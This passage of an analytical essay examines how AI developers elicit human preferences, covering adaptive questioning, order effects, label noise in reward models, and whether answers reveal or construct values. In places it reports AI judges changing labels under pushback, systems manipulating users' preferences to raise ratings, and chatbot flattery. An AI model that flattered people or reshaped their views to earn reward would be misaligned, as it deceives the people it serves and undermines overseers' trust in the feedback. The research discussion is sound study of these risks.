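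| A few features interact | Better after 30 questions | Better after 30 questions |
| The learner cannot see many of the features | Little difference | Little difference |
| Noise in the response | Better, even with a lot of noise | Better only with little noise |
| Noise in the preferences | About the same | About the same |

A late change hurts active selection because the learner keeps using the old answers to choose its new questions. A learner that asks random questions also fits its model to outdated answers, but its choice of questions doesn't depend on them.

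The simulations with if-then rules and interactions test what happens when the learner's model of how people decide is wrong. The learner assumed that each feature adds a fixed amount to a patient's score, which isn't true for someone who cares about dependents only if the patient is young. BALD kept a slight advantage when people followed if-then rules with many features, but in general active selection helped less the further the assumption was from how people actually decided.

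The difference between response noise and preference noise matters most for edge cases. Response noise affects the answer after the person has weighed the options, so it mainly causes errors on close calls. Preference noise makes the weights vary from one question to the next.

Suppose an overseer favours honesty by 0.25 points when one unit of honesty conflicts with one unit of kindness. If response noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, she picks the honest reply 60% of the time. With four units of each at stake, honesty's advantage grows to 1 point and she picks the honest reply 84% of the time, so raising the stakes makes her preference easier to detect. But if the noise is in the weights she gives the two values, it grows along with the stakes, and she picks the honest reply 60% of the time in both cases. A developer would then learn no more from an extreme dilemma than from a mild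 one.

The later study of 404 people gives some idea of which simulations are realistic. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues grouped the participants by how stable their answers were and by how closely the models fitted to each person's separate sessions agreed with each other.

About half of them, 196 people, belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer features over time. They resemble the simulated people who kept only their most important feature, though they changed more gradually. Another 55 changed their answers a lot while their fitted models stayed fairly similar, which looks more like response noise, the condition in which BALD did well.

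The remaining 153 were unstable in both respects. Their estimated weights shifted considerably between sessions, but erratic answers could cause this even if the underlying weights were fixed. For three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one of their sessions also became less accurate as time passed. Constant noise would not cause that decline, so it is better evidence that the weights themselves changed. If these people resemble the simulated ones with varying or changing weights, active selection may have little advantage for more than a third of the sample.

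The researchers could not tell from choices alone why people had changed. Someone who uses fewer features in the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, in which case a developer would want to keep her later answers. Or she may be tired, in which case the developer would want to keep her earlier ones.

### What unstable close calls do to a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions*, by Wenbin Wu, reports three experiments, on human annotators, AI judges and reward models. It suggests that reward models do not learn mainly from clear cases, which makes errors on close calls matter more.

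For the human experiment, Wu adapted studies of choice blindness, in which people often failed to notice that an experimenter had switched the option they chose. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset. Four times each, Wu used the next page to present the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

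This does not mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. In 35% of the swapped trials, the workers' reasons fitted the reply they had originally chosen, so they probably remembered it and did not read the new page closely. Their reasons fitted the swapped reply in 21% of trials and were too vague to match to either in 36%. Ordinary annotation also doesn't swap replies after workers have chosen. Wu did not compare how often people missed swaps on close calls and on clear ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about which labels are least stable.

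Wu then tested fifteen AI models as judges, none of them among today's leading models. After a model had chosen a reply and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some of the resistance depended on the model rereading its own reasons. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, it accepted the statement 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, but six still rejected it almost every time.

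Open disagreement changed answers much more often. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other reply was much better, the typical model changed its answer in 91% of trials. So an AI overseer that gives the same label when asked again may still change it if someone objects.

According to Wu, the models accepted false statements more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu classified a preference as weak if it differed from the human label in the dataset. A model can disagree with a person and still be very sure of its answer, so the finding is not good evidence about close calls.

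The third experiment tested close calls directly, but with simulated errors. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 labelled comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gap between the two replies' scores nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gap left it mostly intact. In the smaller of the two reward models, reversing close calls changed which reply the model preferred in 40% of test comparisons, compared with 23% for reversing clear ones.

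Random errors could also be hard to spot. Reversing 10% of all labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed half of the labels and used the resulting model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the model did no better than chance, even though the scores of its chosen replies kept rising as the number of replies grew.

Wavering overseers would probably do less damage than Wu's targeted reversals. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while people in the kidney studies gave their usual answer on most occasions, even to divisive comparisons. An order effect or a badly worded question would be more like Wu's simulation if it pushed most close calls in the same direction.

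### How adaptive questions can bias an estimate

Adaptive questions can mislead a developer even about someone whose values never change. Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed this for a popular market research method in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. Customers rated how strongly they preferred one product to another, and software chose each pair so that the two products' estimated values were as close as possible, a criterion called utility balance.

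Suppose honesty is worth 3 points to an overseer and kindness is worth 2. The software first asks how much more she values honesty than kindness. Her answer is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. The software then asks how much she values whichever quality now seems less important, because that question looks more balanced, and this time her answer is exact.

| Error in first answer | Stated advantage of honesty | Next question asks about | Estimate for honesty | Estimate for kindness |
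|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 too high | 3 | Kindness | 5 | 2 |
| 2 too low | −1 | Honesty | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | | 4 | 3 |
| True value | 1 | | 3 | 2 |

Her errors cancel out, but on average the estimate for kindness is 50% too high and the one for honesty is 33% too high, so the method also distorts their relative importance. The bias arises because her first error determines the next question. If the software had always asked about kindness next, the average estimates would have been correct.

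Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the question that looks most balanced is often one whose imbalance the software has underestimated. In their simulations, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions. They warn that this could make the person's values appear to change.

They also used data from a survey about laptop bags to check whether people answer balanced questions more carefully, and found no sign that they do. Errors in people's ratings were 16% larger for adaptive questions than for a fixed set.

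Other researchers disputed how serious the bias is. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argued that the analyst can ignore it when using the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded answers under each possible set of values. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extended this argument to surveys that ask for choices. It showed that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, provided the first questions do not depend on the person's preferences and the analyst keeps every answer that influenced later questions. It attributed the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulations to leaving out an initial set of ratings.

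Hauser and Toubia found no relative bias in an adaptive method that asked people to choose between options instead of rating how strongly they preferred one. Most developers ask for choices, so this bias may not be a major problem for them if they keep complete records.

But the argument by Danaf and colleagues assumes that each person has fixed values and that, given those values, their answer can depend on the current question but not on earlier ones. Order effects and anchoring violate the second assumption, even when every answer is kept.

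### How an early answer can steer the rest of a session

Two hypothetical overseers both want honesty and kindness but have never decided how to trade one for the other. For each overseer, the learner starts by giving equal probability to honesty having weight 2 and kindness weight 1, and to the reverse. One overseer has just read about the con man who impersonated a widow's husband, and she picks the honest reply the first time the two values conflict. The other has just read about a frightened patient, and she picks the kind reply.

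Each overseer then treats her first answer as a precedent, as in coherent arbitrariness, and answers the next two conflicts the same way. The learner counts the three answers as independent evidence. For the overseer who chose honesty, its confidence that honesty weighs more rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. For the other overseer, it falls to 5%. If the later answers followed from the first, the learner's confidence should have stayed at 73% for the first overseer and 27% for the other.

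Active selection then gives the two overseers different questions. Asking about the same kind of conflict again would provide only 0.03 bits, down from 0.16 at the start. The learner can learn more by asking how much more one value weighs than the other. It may show the overseer who chose honesty a series of honest but increasingly cruel replies, while the other sees kind replies that contain bigger and bigger lies. These scenarios may also affect the overseers' judgments, since extreme examples can change how people see ordinary ones.

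Either overseer might still change her mind. If a cruel reply makes the first overseer reconsider, her answers will contradict the learner's forecasts. In this example, she would have to give three contrary answers to similar conflicts before the forecast returned to 50%, and the learner would now be less likely to ask her about them. Random selection would keep including such conflicts regardless of her first answers.

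Keswani and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects early answers to be unstable could discard them or give them less weight. But the early answers have already influenced which questions came later, and discarding them breaks one of the conditions that Danaf and colleagues set out. A developer could instead treat the first session as practice and start again with random questions. That would remove the early answers from both the data and the selection, although the practice might have changed what the overseer thinks.

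To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to assign people at random to active or random questioning and then ask everyone the same new questions. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues called for human studies comparing the two methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program updated its estimate after every answer and adapted the next question. Participants first saw three examples of behaviour that fitted a goal set by the researchers, and the experiment measured how well the program recovered that goal. This design can show which questions are efficient, but the participants did not have to work out what they wanted.

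## What the answers can show about a fixed objective

When researchers give participants a goal, they can check whether the goal inferred from the answers matches the one they assigned. A developer who asks overseers to weigh honesty against kindness has no known goal to compare the answers with. Each answer may depend partly on the overseer's values and partly on how she was asked.

### Two unknowns in every answer

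Let d be how much more an overseer values the honest reply than the kind one. Let c be the shift that the context adds, through earlier scenarios, the wording or the answer format. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes:

P(honest reply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + c)))

Suppose she shifts by 1 towards honesty if she reads about the con man first, and by 1 towards kindness if she reads about the frightened patient first. The table shows how often she would pick the honest reply.

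| Comparison | Con man first (c = 1) | No shift (c = 0) | Patient first (c = −1) | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case (d = 3) | 98% | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| Close call (d = 0.2) | 77% | 55% | 31% | 54% |

The same two shifts move the clear case by 10 percentage points and reverse the majority on the close call. They are somewhat larger than the order effects researchers have measured. In the experiment where opposition to diverting a train rose from 32% to 68%, the two orders differed by about 1.5 on this scale, compared with 2 here.

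A developer who always presents the con man first sees only the 77%, which corresponds to a total of 1.2. The overseer might favour honesty by 1.2 with no shift, honesty by 0.2 with a shift of 1, or kindness by 0.8 with a shift of 2. All three possibilities predict 77%, so ten thousand more answers in the same order would only make the estimate of the total more precise.

Using both orders helps, but it doesn't determine her value, d. The developer knows that the two totals, 1.2 and −0.8, are 2 apart, but it doesn't know d or either of the two shifts. If the shifts are equal and opposite, d is 0.2. If the patient's story has no effect and the con man's shifts her by 2, d is −0.8 and she prefers kindness. Lopsided shifts are realistic, since nearly all the movement in the trolley experiments came from putting the push case first.

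Even if the developer added a third group that saw the comparison with nothing before it, those overseers would still answer in a particular format, wording and mood. Treating their answers as free of any shift would therefore depend on a decision about what should count as a neutral context.

Most developers would randomise the order and pool the answers. On the close call this gives 54%, so honesty is again the majority answer. But a model fitted to the pooled answers would estimate d at 0.16 instead of 0.2, because the probability curve flattens away from 50%. The favourable shift adds 22 points to the unshifted 55%, and the unfavourable one subtracts 24. In the clear case, d shrinks from 3 to 2.6. A developer that records the order can avoid this shrinkage by averaging the two totals instead of the two percentages.

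Randomising the order can still point to the wrong preference, though. If the con man's story shifts the overseer by only 0.5 and the patient's by 1.5, she picks the honest reply 67% of the time in one order and 21% in the other. The average is 44%, which suggests she prefers kindness when she in fact slightly prefers honesty.

There may also be no d to recover. An overseer who has never ranked honesty against kindness, and who favours whichever one the last story suggests, could produce the same 77% and 31%. The average would still be 54%, and the fitting procedure would still return 0.16. The random-utility defence assumes that she has a d and that the shifts cancel out, and 0.16 estimates d only if both assumptions hold.

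### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can settle the matter, though enough data of other kinds might.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" considers an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.

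The overseer's answers to the close call fit at least four such pairs.

| What she values | How she turns it into answers |
|---|---|
| Honesty, slightly more than kindness | She leans towards whatever the last story made vivid |
| Honesty after a story about fraud, kindness after one about illness | She makes only random errors |
| Neither | She gives these answers regardless of what she values |
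| Kindness, slightly more than honesty | She tends to pick the reply she values less, and the stories distort this too |

Nobody would take the last two rows seriously, and scientists usually dismiss such hypotheses by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. The third row is simple by this measure, because it needs only a program for the behaviour and a few lines specifying that the person wants nothing. The fourth row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both parts.

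They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it includes facts about bias that are not contained in the behaviour. It has to specify how far an arbitrary number distorts someone's bids, for example, and why it distorts bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. This step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If people's behaviour really does come from goals and a way of pursuing them, a reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest one available. Physicists face a similar problem in separating laws of nature from starting conditions, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But this reply depends on people having such goals, and on the construction view, they may not have them in close calls.

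In principle, a wrong guess about the true reward function can lose a lot of value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is the value lost by not following the best policy for the true reward function. Whatever an AI system does, some reward function that fits the observed human behaviour would give it at least half of the worst possible regret.

People still work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. A developer can use several of these assumptions.

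The usual assumption, made by the Bradley-Terry model, is that people err only at random. This rules out the table's last two rows, but also the first, because leaning towards the last story is not a random error. The model gives each reply a single score, so it can't represent the second row either and produces a compromise.

A developer can instead describe a particular bias and estimate it together with the values, as in the context-shift formula. Someone must then judge that c is a bias. Almost everyone would agree that a reply's position on the screen shouldn't matter. People would agree less about whether the con man's story should matter, since it might be a good reason to worry about deception. Judgments of what is rational also change under questioning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their minds about the rational answer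 to the Allais paradox after hearing an argument.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confident manner that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell them apart by checking whether she relied on the cards or on his manner, provided they knew which part of her reasoning represented each. Overseers' own explanations are a poor substitute for inspecting that reasoning, as the choice-blindness experiments showed.

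### Keeping only the choices that survive a change of context

A developer could avoid the problem by not asking what lies behind the answers. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to do this for economic policy. They treat choices themselves as a guide, rather than as evidence of something deeper.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, one option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the context. If her choice between them depends on the context, the rule doesn't rank them. The rule never ranks something she chose below an alternative she had, and Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. They also proved that its rankings cannot form a cycle, so nobody could use it to run a money pump.

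The rule depends on what counts as context. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for her, but the time at which she chooses, or a number she has just seen, is part of how she chooses, so it counts as context. By this test, the order of scenarios is also context, because the user gets the same reply whichever story the overseer read first. But if the con man's story gave the overseer new information, such as a risk she had not known of, Bernheim and Rangel would say that she faced a different decision afterwards, and her two answers would not conflict.

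"Never" is too strict for noisy labels, since a single slip would break the rule. The natural looser version requires the same reply to win a majority of the time in every context. With shifts of 1 in either direction, a preference passes if d is greater than 1, meaning the overseer would choose that reply more than 73% of the time without any shift. The clear case passes but the close call doesn't, and active selection tends to pick comparisons that fail.

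We can still learn a good deal about trade-offs from what survives. Bernheim and Rangel analyze coherent arbitrariness, in which an anchor changes how much weight a person gives to one of two goods. In a version of this case with replies, the overseer values a unit of kindness at between 0.5 and 2 units of honesty, depending on the context.

| Comparison | If kindness is worth 0.5 | If kindness is worth 2 | Ranking |
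|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units more honest, against 1 unit kinder | Honest reply | Honest reply | Honest reply is better |
| 1 unit more honest, against 1 unit kinder | Honest reply | Kind reply | None |
| 1 unit more honest, against 3 units kinder | Kind reply | Kind reply | Kind reply is better |

The developer therefore learns a range of possible weights for kindness rather than a single weight. The range would be narrower if context mattered less, and if context had no effect, the rule would give the same ranking as ordinary economics. Trying more contexts can only widen the range, so a ranking that has held in two orders may fail in a third.

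Many of the important comparisons will be in the middle row. Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to shrink that row, since they would discard choices that people made when they misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. A developer could likewise discard the label of an overseer who missed a paragraph. It could not discard the con man's effect on those grounds, because the overseer understood both replies.

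The developer also cannot settle the matter by asking her which of her two answers she stands by. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, made in its own context. If it conflicts with an earlier one, deciding which one should count would take a further choice, and so on without end.

### The rational agent inside the person

Other economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen without any bias. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think this approach wrongly treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to recover those preferences.

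In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. This difference in framing hardly seems to justify doubling the value, so at least one of the valuations looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

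Infante and colleagues then ask what would happen if the biases disappeared. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that these facts don't determine which is better. Since he feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent dish, he might as well follow it, and he would violate no principle of reasoning by doing so.

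If a truly rational person must have a ranking that doesn't depend on the display, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to call that ranking Joe's hidden preference. Likewise, an overseer with unlimited time and knowledge might know everything the honest reply and the kind reply would do to the user and still have no answer about which to prefer until she invented one.

The critique doesn't apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The correct answer in such cases doesn't depend on anyone's taste. An overseer who prefers a reply because she misread a dosage has made that kind of mistake.

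It also does little to weaken Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which makes no claim about an inner agent and leaves the middle row unranked. Infante and colleagues complain that this rule is not very helpful. Their deeper objection applies to anyone who discards choices in the hope of finding a complete ranking underneath.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, coherence is a standard for her attitudes, so purified preferences don't have to come from a flawless reasoner inside her, which makes the idea less psychologically strange. But an overseer could make her answers coherent by siding with either honesty or kindness, so a developer couldn't tell from coherence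 alone which label to keep.

### When the objective itself can move

So far, d has been fixed and c temporary. But some shifts last, as about half of the anchoring effect did in the price experiments. If the con man's story makes an overseer permanently stricter about honesty, the developer must decide whether to count the overseer's old values or her new ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for this kind of problem. Standard models of an AI system's decisions use one reward function. This one gives a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs and emotions) and lets the system's actions change that state.

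In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each showing at −100. After one showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to how he was before. What the system should do depends on whether it uses Bob's original ratings or the ratings he gives as a conspiracy theorist.

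| Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Every Bob he could become | Does nothing |

The first row follows from adding the showings' scores over three steps, which are −100, +100 and +100, for a total of 100. The initial Bob's objection lowers the total only once, and the system makes up the loss by changing who gives the ratings.

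Relying on the initial self can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps pushing even after finding that he hates it, because it considers only his original wish.

The researchers compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards the system for unwelcome influence or makes it too cautious to be useful. They think ordinary RLHF most resembles the objective in the second row, because people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can then score well by persuading the reader that it is good, which may be part of why chatbots flatter people.

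The cautious objective in the last row, their own proposal, lets the system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with possible selves in place of contexts, and it has the same weakness. It often permits no action when the selves disagree, as the two Bobs do.

The numbers don't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look good in a different story with the same numbers. If the story were about piano lessons that a reluctant child comes to love, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would side with the later self. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Carroll and colleagues conclude that someone has to make a value judgment.

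They also proved that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximises the ratings a person gives from moment to moment will change that person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged one ever would. A shorter planning horizon removes some of this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets high ratings immediately, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

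The same incentive could arise in questioning, although Carroll and colleagues did not study that. Suppose a learner earns points for predicting an overseer's answers and also controls which story she reads first. On the close call, its best guess is right 55% of the time without a shift, 69% after the patient's story and 77% after the con man's. It would score highest by always showing her the con man's story first, because making her easier to predict earns as many points as understanding her better. Only a learner that plans across several questions would have this incentive. One that picks only the most informative next question gains nothing by making her predictable, but it can still shift her answers by accident.

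Later work addresses which changes should count. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far a system may move people's preferences. It also cites research suggesting that choosing changes preferences mostly when they are already weak or uncertain. If so, c is most likely to turn into d in close calls.

People's judgments about kidney patients drifted, and Keswani and colleagues consider aligning an AI system with the latest judgments, earlier ones or some combination. They think the choice depends on why people changed, which the answers alone did not show. If people were learning what they thought, a developer can model that learning and align the system with the judgments people will eventually reach.

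### What each view can conclude from the same labels

The table below applies the three views to the labels in the first table. Its last row adds a result in which the overseer considers both stories together, decides for honesty and keeps to that decision.

| Labels | If questions reveal values | If questions construct values | If questions complete values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 88% for honesty | She already had a strong preference for honesty | Her preference holds in both contexts tried | Her values had already settled this case |
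| 77% and 31% for honesty | She has a weak preference for honesty, if the shifts cancel | Each order produced its own preference, and 54% describes the mix of orders | Her values allowed either answer |
| She considers both stories and settles on honesty | She has found the preference she had all along | She has constructed a third answer, which may be stable | She has made a decision that now belongs to her values |

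All three views allow the developer to train on the clear case, but only the first and third treat that case as evidence of a value that existed before the questions. None of them justifies interpreting the 77% from a single order as a preference of 1.2.

The two views lead to different ways of handling the close call. Someone who thinks the questions reveal values can train on the pooled 54%, correct the shrinkage and collect more labels to make the estimate precise. That is reasonable if the overseer has a value and the shifts cancel, but the labels can't establish either assumption. On the construction view, more labels would only measure the effect of the developer's own questionnaire more precisely. The developer could leave the pair out of training or choose a policy for such cases, but it would have to take responsibility for that policy rather than attribute it to the overseer.

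On the completion view, the developer should show the overseer both stories, let her decide, and use that decision in place of her earlier labels. The developer could then describe the result as her value from that day on, but not as the value she held before. Nor could it assume that another overseer with the same starting point would have decided the same way.

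## Tests that separate stable values from constructed answers

A single answer from an overseer is consistent with all three views. A developer learns more by asking her again later, with different wording, with the order of the replies swapped, or about a related case. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using these checks to sort the answers in training data into four types.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | What they suggest |
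|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, which another context could change | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as a rating of a reply nobody read | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Train on it |

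Their tests assume that a genuine preference should survive changes that have nothing to do with the substance of the question:

- The developer repeats a question later. Conflicting answers suggest a non-attitude.
- The developer rewords a question without changing its meaning. Conflicting answers suggest a constructed preference.
- The developer swaps the positions of two replies. Conflicting answers suggest carelessness or anchoring.
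- The developer asks about different cases that involve the same value. Answers that don't fit together suggest that the person has no position, or has one that is still unsettled.

Swapping two replies on the screen does not show whether an earlier scenario influenced the answer, so that needs a separate test. The checks also miss overseers who consistently interpret the question differently from the developer. An overseer who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" could pass all four checks, even if the developer meant "informative".

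### The same reply, rated twice

Ghafouri and colleagues tested consistency over time on data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). About 1,500 people from 75 countries had typed their own prompts to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so it wouldn't anchor their later ratings.

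Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person rated identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The gap averaged 35 points.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
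| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe only the inconsistent ratings. They don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because the 44 cases leave out every repeat where the scores were close.

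The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the pattern partly results from their method. The study also provides very little evidence about edge cases, because only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The researchers classified three of those four as constructed preferences.

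It is also unclear how much time passed between the ratings. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average. After the first turn of a conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model at once, and a model can produce the same text twice. One of the 44 prompts was "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which few people would type on two occasions. Some of the "repeats" may therefore be identical replies that a person saw and scored together. If so, the gaps show that people use sliders carelessly and don't measure whether their preferences last.

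The researchers' wider count has a related problem. Of 683 pairs of similar items, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, people may have liked one reply better.

### The same request in different words

The test of wording used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Each person saw the prompts in a different random order. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

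Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three pairs to be equivalent.

| Equivalent pair | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

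One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, then a score of 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The averages suggest two kinds of instability. People changed their ratings of the security prompts in both directions, and the changes cancelled out, as the random-utility account would predict. Their changes on the reactor prompts moved the average by 15 points.

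However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and those decisions are debatable. For example, one security prompt asks for "detailed steps", while the other specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses. Each person also saw the two versions at different points in a long session, so earlier prompts may have caused some of the individual differences.

In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse. In 7.9% of comparisons, people rated that prompt more than 15 points less harmful than its partner. The researchers interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes, but acknowledge that some people may have unusual values.

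### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. If the split reflects real inconsistency, pooling everyone's ratings makes the data more permissive than using only the more consistent half's ratings would.

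But they measured this by comparing the spread of a person's ratings within each theme, such as child safety, with the spread across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. The measure did not use repeated questions. Suppose one rater scores five child-safety prompts between 90 and 100, while another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because she thinks they differ in severity. If their ratings of other prompts are similarly spread, the second rater will look less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next month. The 13-point gap may partly reflect the difference between people who condemn a whole subject and people who make distinctions within it.

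The researchers also simulated small annotation teams by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure seems to add the two results together. Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some labels on borderline prompts.

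Filtering can clearly change the labels, but it's still an open question whether it improves a reward model, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance. Filtering by their measure might also remove a more permissive opinion that people sincerely hold.

### Why consistency is not enough

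An overseer can give the same answer twice because she remembers the first one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats, and preferably using a separate session. The PluriHarms raters typically took 65 minutes to answer about 210 questions. At that pace, 20 items take about six minutes, and an overseer may well remember a vivid scenario about a dead father for longer than that.

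Waiting longer before asking a question again makes people less likely to repeat their earlier answer from memory. It doesn't address coherent arbitrariness, in which people's first answer is arbitrary and their later answers are consistent with it. A developer can detect this only by comparing people who began with different questions.

Inconsistent answers are also ambiguous, because they can come from a weak preference or from no preference. Someone who prefers one reply 75% of the time will give matching answers to two independent repeats 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 items, these two people would average 12.5 and 10 matches, a difference that chance could easily hide. With so few repeats, a developer can find people who are wildly erratic but can't distinguish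 a weak preference from no preference in one overseer.

### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

A developer can also exploit the fact that answers depend on the method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes. Participants learned a game in which a van loses a point for most moves, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants then compared pairs of short routes.

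An algorithm might assume that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far, or the route whose decisions give up fewer points compared with the best possible play. These criteria conflict when a van collects a coin but drives away from its destination.

The researchers tried showing people the relevant number beside each route, training them to use one criterion, and changing the question. They also tested whether the training carried over to a different game.

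| Intervention | People per group | Answers moved towards points so far | Answers moved towards better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
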